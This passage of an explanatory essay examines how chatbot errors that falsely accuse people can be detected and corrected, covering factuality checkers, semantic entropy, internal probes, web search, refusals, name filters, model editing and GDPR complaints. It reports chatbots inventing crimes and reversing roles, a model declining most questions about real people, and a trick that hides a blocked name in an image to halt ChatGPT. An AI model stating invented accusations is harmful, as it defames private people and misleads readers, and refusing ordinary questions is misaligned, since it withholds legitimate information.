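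Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, measured this effect in GPT-4o mini. They used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs false versions of Wikipedia facts with articles altered to support them. The model scored how well a summary agreed with an article, whether or not the article was true. With ordinary articles, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one 0.2% of the time. With altered articles, where the unsupported summary was true, this rose to about 3%. The effect was small even for well-known facts. GPT-4o mini would know much less about the clerk, so the articles about her would probably outweigh its prior knowledge.

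### When a false claim uses the right words

A role inversion can use only words from the source. "The court convicted the clerk after the manager reported the fraud" shares nearly every word with a correct account in which the clerk reported the fraud and the manager was convicted, so a checker that relies on shared words will approve it.

Older checkers rely to some degree on surface features such as word overlap. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a simple classifier to predict from such features whether people had judged a summary accurate. They called a summary "easy" if the classifier was confidently right about it and "hard" if it was confidently wrong. All six automatic metrics they tested did worse on the hard summaries, and the performance of the two oldest dropped the most. Adding a sentence with no content to a summary also raised its score on some metrics. GPT-4o mini was the most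 robust of the six, which is a reason to prefer language models as checkers.

Language models can also mistake an accusation for a fact. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had models extract statements from short texts. One text read "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing." The model extracted "girl steals" and labelled it as factual. An entailment model, a program that classifies whether one text follows from another, also classified the statement as following from the text. The human annotators labelled it as wrong.

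The same group found similar confusion in a text where a woman only said that she loved an outfit. In early trials, various models were right only about 65% of the time when asked whether a text asserted such an embedded statement. The study used 30 texts and two older models, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, and the accusation is a single example. But the mistake would matter a great deal for the clerk, because if one of the articles reported that the manager had tried to blame her, a checker could read it as proof that she was guilty.

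*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested on a larger scale whether models treat reports differently from facts. A model first estimated how likely something was, such as rain, given wet ground. It then received new information that should raise or lower the estimate, introduced either as "Here is something else you learned" or as "Someone said that". The information moved the estimates by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points in the expected direction. In 13 of 15 model configurations, the "someone said" wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points, and in the other two it made almost no difference.

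Most of the models therefore gave hearsay a little less weight than facts. This test can't show whether the difference should have been larger, because the data don't specify a correct difference and the scenes are harmless. In a story about a crime, the speaker's identity also matters. A judge announcing a verdict deserves more trust than a suspect blaming a colleague, but "someone said" could describe either.

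Checkers can also flag accurate text as wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judging program that penalised text for accurately reporting someone else's mistake. Such a program might flag a correct statement that the manager had falsely blamed the clerk.

*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) looked for this kind of distortion in rewrites of real news. Three models rewrote about 2,000 articles, once as a summary and once as a story from an assigned point of view, such as a victim's or a neighbour's. Each text was then judged against the article by the two models that had not written it.

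The judges found swaps of perpetrator and victim in 1.2% of the stories and in none of the summaries. That is good news for chatbots that summarise an article they have retrieved. But the category covers only perpetrators and victims, so a summary that turned a whistleblower into the culprit might not have counted. The judges found lost attribution far more often, reporting on average that 45% of summaries stated as fact something the article had credited to a source such as the police. The exact figure is unreliable because the judges differed so much in strictness.

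The study also shows why searching for contradictions is not enough. One article reported that a man had allegedly raped his former partner. In the story, their conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", which contradicts nothing in the article but leaves out who allegedly committed the assault. Of 1,445 stories about non-neutral events, 562 contained no contradictions. At least one judge found a distortion of who was responsible for what in 34% of those 562, but both judges found one in only 27 (about 5%), so the estimate depends heavily on which judge one trusts.

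The judges disagreed in 66% of cases where they thought the distortion affected the perpetrator's responsibility, compared with 3% of other cases. Park and colleagues conclude that judging is hardest where blame is at stake. These figures probably exaggerate the difference in difficulty, because a judge recorded who was affected only after finding a distortion. The first group therefore contains cases that at least one judge had flagged, while the second seems to include the many texts that neither judge had flagged.

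### Asking the same question several times

A checker with no source can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) gives the example of the capital of France. A model that has learned the answer will reply "Paris" every time, while one that hasn't may reply "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin". *HalluScan* (2026) describes two well-known methods of this type. SelfCheckGPT measures how well several answers agree, and *semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning before measuring agreement.

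Semantic entropy works in three steps. The program collects a number of answers to the same question, with some randomness switched on. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "She reported the fraud" and "The fraud came to light because of her report" count as one answer. It then calculates

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. H is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more groups. This table applies the formula to ten invented answers about the clerk's part in the fraud.

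| Ten answers | H |
|---|---|
| All ten: she reported it | 0 |
| All ten: she committed it | 0 |
| Eight: she reported it; two: she committed it | 0.72 |
| Eight: she committed it; two: she reported it | 0.72 |
| Six different stories, given by 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 answers | 2.45 |

The method would flag the six different stories, since one would expect pure invention to vary from sample to sample. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and ChatGPT told Holmen several different stories on the same day. But H is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong, so a model that always calls the clerk a criminal looks as reliable as one that always calls her a whistleblower. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of methods that compare samples.

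Programs often group answers by using an entailment model to decide whether two of them mean the same thing. If that model relies on shared words, it might group "The clerk reported the manager" with "The manager reported the clerk", so that contradictory answers seem to agree.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well detection methods catch errors that a model repeats. They asked four open models trivia and science questions and collected 15 randomly sampled answers to each, plus the model's most likely answer. An error counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. The table compares methods by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The ranges cover the four models and both sets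 of questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same classifier, combined with one for a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The low scores for semantic entropy follow almost directly from its definition, since an error repeated every time has an entropy near zero. The other methods did worse too, which is more informative. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made fewer of the errors that vary but about as many of the repeated ones. If this continues, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that can't be detected by repeating the question.

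Role inversions may often be of that kind. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model retains no information about the clerk's role and relies on the usual mixture of 70% culprits, 15% victims, 10% witnesses or whistleblowers and 5% reporters. If it picked roles in those proportions, the chance of ten answers all calling her the culprit would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But chatbots often run at a lower *temperature*, a setting that makes likely words even likelier. At the temperature of 0.5 that Tan and colleagues used, the new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the original ones. If a single word determined the role, the culprit's share would rise to 93%, and the chance of all ten answers calling her the culprit would be about 50%, which would make a guess look like a confident answer.

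A second model is useful because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated one error every time. But two models could both describe the clerk as a culprit if both learned that people connected with frauds usually are.

### Looking inside the model

Classifiers that read a model's internal activity, called *probes*, need only one answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score every token as the model writes it. The simplest version calculates

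p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at that token, and w and b are values that the probe learns in training. The function σ turns the result into a probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date, place or citation.

The researchers needed many correctly labelled examples to train the probes, so they had models write long answers to factual questions. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates and similar details, searched the web for each, and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information".

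On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. A stronger version, which also adjusts the model slightly, reached 0.90, while an adapted form of semantic entropy reached 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct details, the stronger probe caught 72% of the invented ones. Probes also worked well on text from other models. The researchers still consider them too unreliable for practical use. When they made a model stop answering whenever the probe flagged a detail, they reduced errors meaningfully but lost about half of the correct answers.

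These results concern invented details. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors instead state a false relation between real people or things, which leaves no invented name or date to find. For example, "The court convicted the clerk" can be false even though the court and the clerk are both real. The probes may still catch some of these errors, because the labels sometimes covered whole phrases. They also detected many wrong answers in mathematics, which contain no invented names, so the probes may respond to some broader sign of error. The researchers did not measure how well the probes detect swapped roles.

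There is reason to expect poor results from detectors that rely on a model's internal activity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors with no basis in the model's weights from errors based on a false association learned in training. The second kind produces internal activity similar to that of correct recall, because in both cases the model reproduces a strong statistical link. A chatbot that strongly associates the clerk with "fraud" and "convicted" could therefore show similar activity when it calls her a criminal and when it recalls a true fact.

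Probes could also raise false alarms about accurate statements on obscure people, such as the clerk. The biographical questions used for the probes were about famous people, and the researchers counted details with insufficient information as invented, so true but poorly documented details would often get that label. A probe could learn from this to react to obscurity as well as falsehood, much as some features in Gemma react to unfamiliar names.

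Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Hallu Entity*, tested less compute-intensive methods on 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. They divided the biographies into 18,785 short pieces, such as a date or a job title, and marked 15% of the pieces as false. They ran the text through 17 other models and calculated how uncertain each model was about every word. The simplest scores, based only on how probable each word was, flagged far too many correct pieces, because names and numbers are hard to predict even when they are correct.

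The methods did worst when false details were rare. In the 54 biographies where fewer than 10% of the pieces were false, all the methods scored around 0.2 on F1, even with the threshold that gave the best result. F1 is high only if a detector catches most errors and most of its flags are right. If 7% of the pieces were false, a program that flagged everything would score 0.13, so the methods were only a little better than flagging everything. An answer about the clerk that is wrong only about her role in the fraud would also have few false details.

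### Why most flags can be wrong

The poor results for rare errors come partly from arithmetic, and they would affect a much better detector too. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling program on passages from Wikipedia in which they had planted known errors. It found 729 of the 904 errors, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The share of its flags that are right is

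precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)),

where r is the share of errors it finds, f is the share of correct details it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all details that are false. This table applies the formula to 10,000 details.

| False details | Errors found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 1,578 | 0.5% |
| 100 (1%) | 81 | 1,564 | 5% |
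| 1,000 (10%) | 806 | 1,422 | 36% |
| 3,000 (30%) | 2,418 | 1,106 | 69% |

As chatbots improve, a flag from the same detector becomes less likely to be right. The detector is useful for a model that gets 30% of its details wrong but almost useless for one that gets 1% wrong. For half of the flags to be right at an error rate of 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 15.8% to about 0.8%.

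False alarms also add up within an answer. If a biography contains 20 correct details, each with a 15.8% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.842²⁰, or about 97%, assuming the alarms are independent. Nearly every such biography would come with a warning, and readers would soon ignore the warnings.

These rates come from one 2025 program, tested on subjects with Wikipedia pages. A newer program may do better on such subjects. The rates could be worse for the clerk, because there is less for the program to find. A developer could reduce false alarms by checking only statements that accuse someone, since a biography contains few. The detector would then have to recognise every accusation, including mild ones such as "was involved in the fraud".

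### What a reader can notice

The clerk's neighbour has none of these tools when he reads the answer. He can check it only against what he already knows, roughly that she works in the housing office and that somebody there committed fraud. If the answer gets both details right, he is likely to trust the rest.

These details are poor evidence for the accusation. They show that the model connects the clerk with the fraud, but a correct answer and a role inversion both require that connection, so the details don't help to tell the two apart. In Holmen's case, the correct family details made an invented murder more believable.

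Sentence structure also makes the errors harder to detect. In the GPT-3.5 biographies, Yeh and colleagues found false content in 9% of the first six words of sentences, 25% of the middle and 36% of the last six words. Sentences often begin with the person's name or "she", which the question supplied, and end with a date, place or title that the model has to add. Readers therefore see several correct details before they reach the words most likely to be false.

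The neighbour could ask the question again in a new conversation. If the chatbot gives a different account, he has good reason to doubt both, but he would learn very little from a repeated accusation, for the same reason that semantic entropy fails on repeated errors. He would do better to open a linked article and check whom the court convicted. But he has little reason to do this unless the answer already seems wrong, as Judge Durkin observed about people who search Google for James Keene.

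### When a search finds nothing

If the neighbour searches, the two articles can correct a role inversion. But a court report about a namesake would seem to confirm an identity merger, even to an automated checker that matches names. If the chatbot has invented a theft from a charity, he will find nothing about it.

Finding nothing is strong evidence only if a search would have found the event had it happened. Let p be the probability that the accusation is true before the search, and d the probability that a search would find a real event of that kind. Assuming that a search never turns up an event that didn't happen, then

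P(true | nothing found) = p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 50% in two invented cases. Newspapers would almost certainly cover a senator's conviction, so d might be 95%, and an empty search lowers the probability to about 5%. For a private person's minor conviction in a small town, d might be 30%, and an empty search lowers the probability only to about 41%. The search could miss a real conviction because no article was ever written, or because the article is behind a paywall, leaves out the name, or no longer appears in search results after the person asked Google to remove it.

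The starting value of 50% is arbitrary. Few housing clerks have been to prison, so a realistic starting value would be far lower. How far the chatbot's statement should raise the probability depends on how often such accusations are true, which researchers haven't measured.

A fair checker needs a separate label for claims it can neither confirm nor refute. Treating these claims as false will discredit many true statements about private people, but accepting them all will let invented crimes through. Demir and Canbaz used such a label, and their models did worst on it. Obeso and colleagues merged it with "not supported" when they trained their probes. FActScore does much the same, and Zhao and colleagues found that some claims marked as unsupported in this way were not mistakes.

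Specific invented claims are easier to disprove. ChatGPT cited a Washington Post article as evidence against Jonathan Turley, and the newspaper could check that no such article existed. The vaguer claim that the clerk "once served time for theft" includes no court, year or newspaper to check. She knows it is false, but no article records that she never stole from a charity.

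## Do web search, refusals and corrections prevent these errors?

Once a company learns that its chatbot has falsely accused someone, it can give the model documents to answer from, have it decline to answer, block the person's name, or try to change the model's weights. In Europe, the accused person can also demand a correction under data protection law. Inventing a crime, attributing a namesake's crime to the person and reversing the person's role in a crime are errors with different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

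### Replacing memory with web search

Search should help most against invention, because it gives the model true information to use. After OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that searches the web when a user asks who someone is, the chatbot stopped claiming that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his sons, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In its complaint on his behalf, noyb (2025) concedes that search may have made a repeat less likely. But OpenAI had also changed the model, and ChatGPT had given Holmen several different stories on the same day, so the murder claim might not have recurred even without either change.

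Web search can still lead to errors because it may return a court report about a namesake or, as apparently happened to Martin Bernklau, articles the person wrote about others. Binns and Edwards (2024) point out in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that the model may also mix in material from its weights. For instance, if the articles don't mention what the clerk did next, the model may fill the gap from memory.

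Search can also find false claims that are already online. Binns discovered that a website had quoted him on robot actors and placed him at Cambridge, although he teaches at Oxford and had never spoken to the site. He and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model wrote the quotation. A chatbot that finds the page could cite it. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that Microsoft's Bing repeated ChatGPT's false harassment claim about him. Bing could search the web, so it may have picked up the claim from reports about ChatGPT's mistake.

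Most measurements of search-based answers concern law or news, not private people. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of legal questions. In one, general-purpose models hallucinated in 58% to 88% of answers about US federal court cases. In the other, document-retrieving research tools from two legal publishers each hallucinated in more than 17% of queries. The studies used different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much retrieval helps, but the second shows that many errors remain even with a professional database.

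In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters judge about 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20%. The study didn't compare these answers with answers given without retrieval. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues compared the same models with and without retrieval, and found that retrieval reduced hallucinations only slightly.

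An average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose a model without search falsely accuses people like the clerk in 1% of its answers. With search, it finds the right articles three times out of four and misreads them 0.2% of the time. Otherwise it finds nothing and relies on its memory. Its average rate of false accusations falls to 0.75 × 0.2% + 0.25 × 1% = 0.4%.

Now suppose the court report about the burglar displaces the right articles in a fifth of all searches, and the model attributes the burglary to the clerk in half of those cases. The rate becomes 0.55 × 0.2% + 0.20 × 50% + 0.25 × 1%, or about 10%. In this invented example, search more than halves the risk for a clerk with a distinctive name and raises it tenfold for one with a convicted namesake. For the clerk with the distinctive name, most of the remaining risk comes from searches that find nothing, and the model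 could avoid that risk by declining to answer in those cases.

### Declining to answer about private people

Binns and Edwards describe two ways to make a model more reluctant to write about people. A company can add hidden instructions to every conversation, telling the model to avoid defamatory statements or people on a list. It can also train the model further to prefer answers that leave out information about particular people. Binns and Edwards expect both methods to help somewhat without being foolproof, and to make the model less useful for legitimate questions. Gemma-4-12B, which declined most questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, gives an idea of how much usefulness could be lost.

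OpenAI also claims to exclude websites that aggregate personal information from its training text. Binns and Edwards find it unclear what this covers, and note that private people also appear in news reports, books and organisations' websites. Removing text protects privacy but doesn't make the remaining statements true. A model trained on less text about private people has less information about them, so it will invent more unless it also declines to answer more often.

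A refusal protects the clerk from a false accusation, but it withholds the fact that she exposed a fraud, which is to her credit and might help her find another job. It also can't correct a reader who has already seen the false version elsewhere.

A narrower rule would let the model answer, but connect a person with a crime only if a retrieved document supports the claim. Suppose that, in 10,000 answers about lightly documented people, a model gives 3,000 useful true answers, including 60 that mention a real crime, and makes 20 false accusations. Declining every question would prevent all 20 but lose all 3,000 useful answers. If the search finds a document for half of the real crimes, the narrower rule would remove only the mention of the crime from 30 true answers.

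This rule would have stopped the story about Holmen, since no document supported it. It would be less effective against merging and role inversion, because a real article contains the clerk's name, or her namesake's, along with the word "convicted". A second model could check the claim against the article, though the models in Demir and Canbaz's test missed about one swapped name in eleven. This check would help little if the article were about a namesake and nothing in it showed that she was a different person.

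### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding when a conversation included the name David Mayer. They soon found that several other names had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain, the television presenter David Faber and Guido Scorza, an Italian privacy regulator. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a filter outside the model. When one of the names appeared, the filter cut off the answer, displayed a message such as "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat.

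Hood's name was probably the first on the list. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed in April 2023, before his lawyers' deadline, to filter out the false statements about him, and that its reporters ran into the block a few months later. ChatGPT had also been telling users that Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, was dead. He says that when he asked OpenAI to erase his data that year, it responded by filtering his name.

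The reasons for some of the other blocks are less clear. According to Turley, Zittrain never asked for his name to be blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that the block on Scorza's name followed a request to delete his data. OpenAI did not block the name of Mark Walters, who was suing it at the time. The company publicly explained only the block on David Mayer, which it had lifted by 3 December 2024. It told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name.

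A filter costs the company little, takes effect at once, and works whether or not the model has correct information about the person. But these filters covered only ChatGPT. Ars Technica found that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies build products on its models, so another company's chatbot could still have repeated the false story about Hood. A filter that looks for an exact name also misses a reply that refers to him only as "the mayor of Hepburn Shire".

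The filter also affects everyone else with the same name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. Other people can also use a blocked name to interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, hid the name in faint lettering inside an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

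Turley objects that OpenAI erased him instead of correcting its error, and says the company never contacted him. He asks whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten. The answer may depend on the person. Turley, a law professor who writes for the public, loses publicity when a popular chatbot can't mention him. Holmen, who has no public role, might prefer not to be mentioned. In Hood's case, the block also hides the fact that he reported the bribes.

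MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against what it considers censorship by technology companies, reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT still blocked Turley's name. It is unclear whether any of the blocks remain in late 2026.

### Changing what the model has learned

A filter does not change the model's weights. Editing the weights to correct facts about the clerk can also change what the model says about other people, because the weights contain no separate entry for her.

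The most thorough method is to remove the texts about someone from the training data and train the model again, which is very expensive. A company can reduce the cost by saving copies of the weights during training and restarting from the last copy made before those texts were used. The earlier the texts appeared in training, the more of it the company has to repeat. *Unlearning* methods instead use a shorter round of training to weaken the influence of chosen texts. According to Binns and Edwards, this makes the model worse at other tasks, and the damage grows with the amount of text being removed. Handling many removal requests together does less damage than handling them one at a time.

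Binns and Edwards expect that making a model forget obscure people will take fewer resources, since few texts mention them. That is encouraging for the clerk, who appears in only two articles. But most tests of unlearning measure whether a model has forgotten a document, and a document can mention many people. Making the model forget the article about the manager's conviction, in order to protect the clerk, would also remove a true report about him. If the model still recognised her name afterwards, it might invent a new story about her.

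*Model editing* changes a fact in the model instead of removing it. Meng and colleagues, whose work Binns and Edwards describe, found that a model relies heavily on particular layers to recall facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They then calculated a small change to the weights in those layers that makes the model give a different answer.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why an edit can have side effects. Let c be the layer's input pattern for the clerk's name, v the output it now produces, and v′ the output that would lead the model to call her a whistleblower. The smallest change to the weights that turns v into v′ also changes the output for any other name with input pattern k by

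change for the other name = (v′ − v) × (k·c) / (c·c).

The last factor measures how much the two patterns overlap. If it is 0.2, the other person's output moves by 20% of the clerk's correction. Meng and colleagues reduce this disturbance by accounting for which patterns are common in ordinary text, but they can't remove it for every name. The clerk and the burglar who shares her name have nearly the same pattern unless the surrounding words separate them, so an edit could make the model describe the burglar as a whistleblower.

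Edits of this kind work reasonably well even when the question is reworded. After an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, a model asked about a famous 300-metre iron tower still gives the new location. Meng and colleagues later reported a method that can insert tens of thousands of facts into one model.

A fact can sometimes still be recovered after an edit. In 2023, Patil, Hase and Bansal used methods of this type to delete facts from GPT-J, an open model. By rephrasing questions and reading the model's inner layers, they recovered the deleted answer as much as 38% of the time. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer appeared in a short list of candidates, which is easier than getting it in an ordinary chat. An edit also applies to only one model, so a company that trains a new one on the same text has to repeat the correction.

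Editing seems better suited to role inversion than to the other errors. If a model has learned to connect the clerk with the fraud but not what she did, an edit can supply the missing role. An invented crime may have no stored fact behind it. The false story about Holmen seems to have come from general patterns in text and details in his own questions. There may be nothing specific to delete, although Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that he and noyb fear the false information is still in the model. Teaching the model the truth about him would mean adding personal details about a private man. The alternative is to train it to decline to answer questions about him.

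### Does a model hold personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay. People can ask a company to correct data about them or, in some circumstances, to erase it. Independent regulators enforce these rights, so someone who can't afford a defamation suit can still file a complaint with them.

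In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a finished large language model contains no personal data, although its training text certainly does. Binns and Edwards, who disagree, summarise the argument using an invented sentence, "Mia Müller has lied". The commissioner argues that the model holds only fragments of words, such as "ia" and "Mü", which it later assembles into sentences, and that training turns the text into abstract numbers that no longer refer to anyone. On this view, if "Mü" and "ller" often occur together, that is a pattern of language and not information about a woman called Müller. OpenAI similarly states that its models don't store copies of the text they learn from.

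Binns and Edwards reply that GPT-4 has a single token for the name "Müller" but represents it differently depending on the surrounding words, which can be enough to distinguish two footballers who share the name. Encrypted text is also a set of unreadable numbers, yet it remains personal data for a company that has the key. And a pattern of language can carry information about a person, as when "2008 US Presidential Election winner" makes "Obama" a likely continuation.

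They accept that the commissioner may be right about people who don't appear online at all. A model might link "Mia" and "Müller" with lying because of many other people with one of those names, without holding any information about a particular Mia Müller. The argument that a model contains personal data is therefore strongest for famous people, weaker for the clerk and weakest for someone like Holmen. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, found that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and left regulators to judge each case.

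A false answer can be personal data even if the model holds nothing about the person. Jansen argued in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that the answer's status depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. By that test, Holmen has a good case that ChatGPT's answer about him was personal data, because it mixed the invented murders with correct details of his life and presented them as a story the national media had covered.

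The two sides also disagree about what the law can require of a company that can't reliably correct its model. noyb says, "The technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Hanff went further and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because a filter on his name didn't erase his data. OpenAI doesn't seem to have complied. The demand has some precedent in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models in several cases of harm to consumers.

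Binns and Edwards propose weighing the harm done and the seriousness of the violation in each request against the burden of correction. That burden includes the energy used in retraining and the loss to other users if the model gets worse. Under this test, a false claim that someone was convicted of murder would justify a much more burdensome correction than a wrong birthday would.

The law may change in the companies' favour. noyb wrote in 2026 that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which holds the presidency of the EU's Council, would let AI companies' commercial interests override people's data protection rights. noyb is a campaign group that opposes the proposal, and this is its interpretation.

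### What happened after people complained

People can ask OpenAI for corrections, but the company warns in its privacy policy that it "may not be able to correct the inaccuracy in every instance" because its models are complex. In those cases, it suggests that they ask for their information to be removed from ChatGPT's output, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI has mostly responded to the best-known complaints in this way.

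| Person and year of complaint | False information | Response from OpenAI | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, 2023 | Convicted of bribery | Agreed to filter the statements; ChatGPT blocked his name | None |
| Alexander Hanff, 2023 | Dead | Blocked his name, by his account | None reported |
| Lukasz Olejnik, 2023 | Errors in a biography | Refused to correct them | Poland; investigation open in 2024 |
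| Max Schrems, 2024 | Wrong date of birth | Refused to correct it; offered to block it | Austria, then Ireland; pending in late 2025 |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen, 2025 | Convicted of murdering his sons | Sent a standard reply | Norway, then Ireland; pending in late 2026 |

Olejnik, a security researcher, had asked ChatGPT for a biography of himself. CPO Magazine reports that the Polish authorities warned from the start that the investigation would be slow. Schrems, who founded noyb, was the complainant in its first case against OpenAI. OpenAI told him that correcting his birth date was technically impossible and offered to block the information in answers to certain prompts, such as his name. Blocking would keep the wrong date out of those answers but would not correct it.

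The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records how Schrems's complaint moved between regulators. The Austrian authority attempted a settlement in May 2024. OpenAI then answered his request for access to his data, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September, the Austrian authority decided the case was not its alone to handle, and by January 2025 the complaint had reached the complaints unit of Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

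In Holmen's case, noyb tried to avoid the same transfer by filing the complaint against OpenAI's American company. It argued that the Dublin office, where it could find only 22 employees on LinkedIn, had no real control over ChatGPT. Ireland became the lead regulator anyway. The last entry in noyb's log of the case is from June 2025, and the complaint was still pending 20 months after noyb filed it.

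The complaint also asks the regulator to restrict the use of Holmen's data during the investigation. Its request to delete the false output is partly easy to meet, because the original conversation still existed when noyb filed the complaint and OpenAI can delete it. The complaint also requests retraining the model to be accurate about one private man, which is much harder for the same reasons that editing is difficult. A regulator would also need to decide how many correct answers count as success.

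The table covers only a few well-known complaints. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, each represented by one news article, and could classify the reported responses in 6,893 of them. Their categories include restrictions, lawsuits, compensation and denial. They argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying the feedback that regulators and courts need.

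The study covers AI failures of every kind and records what the press reported, not whether a company kept its promise or the harm stopped. Those outcomes matter because a correction may not last. Microsoft deleted the false content about Bernklau, but it soon returned. Testing whether a correction worked would require asking the same questions many times before and after it, with search on and off, and repeating the test when the company released its next model.
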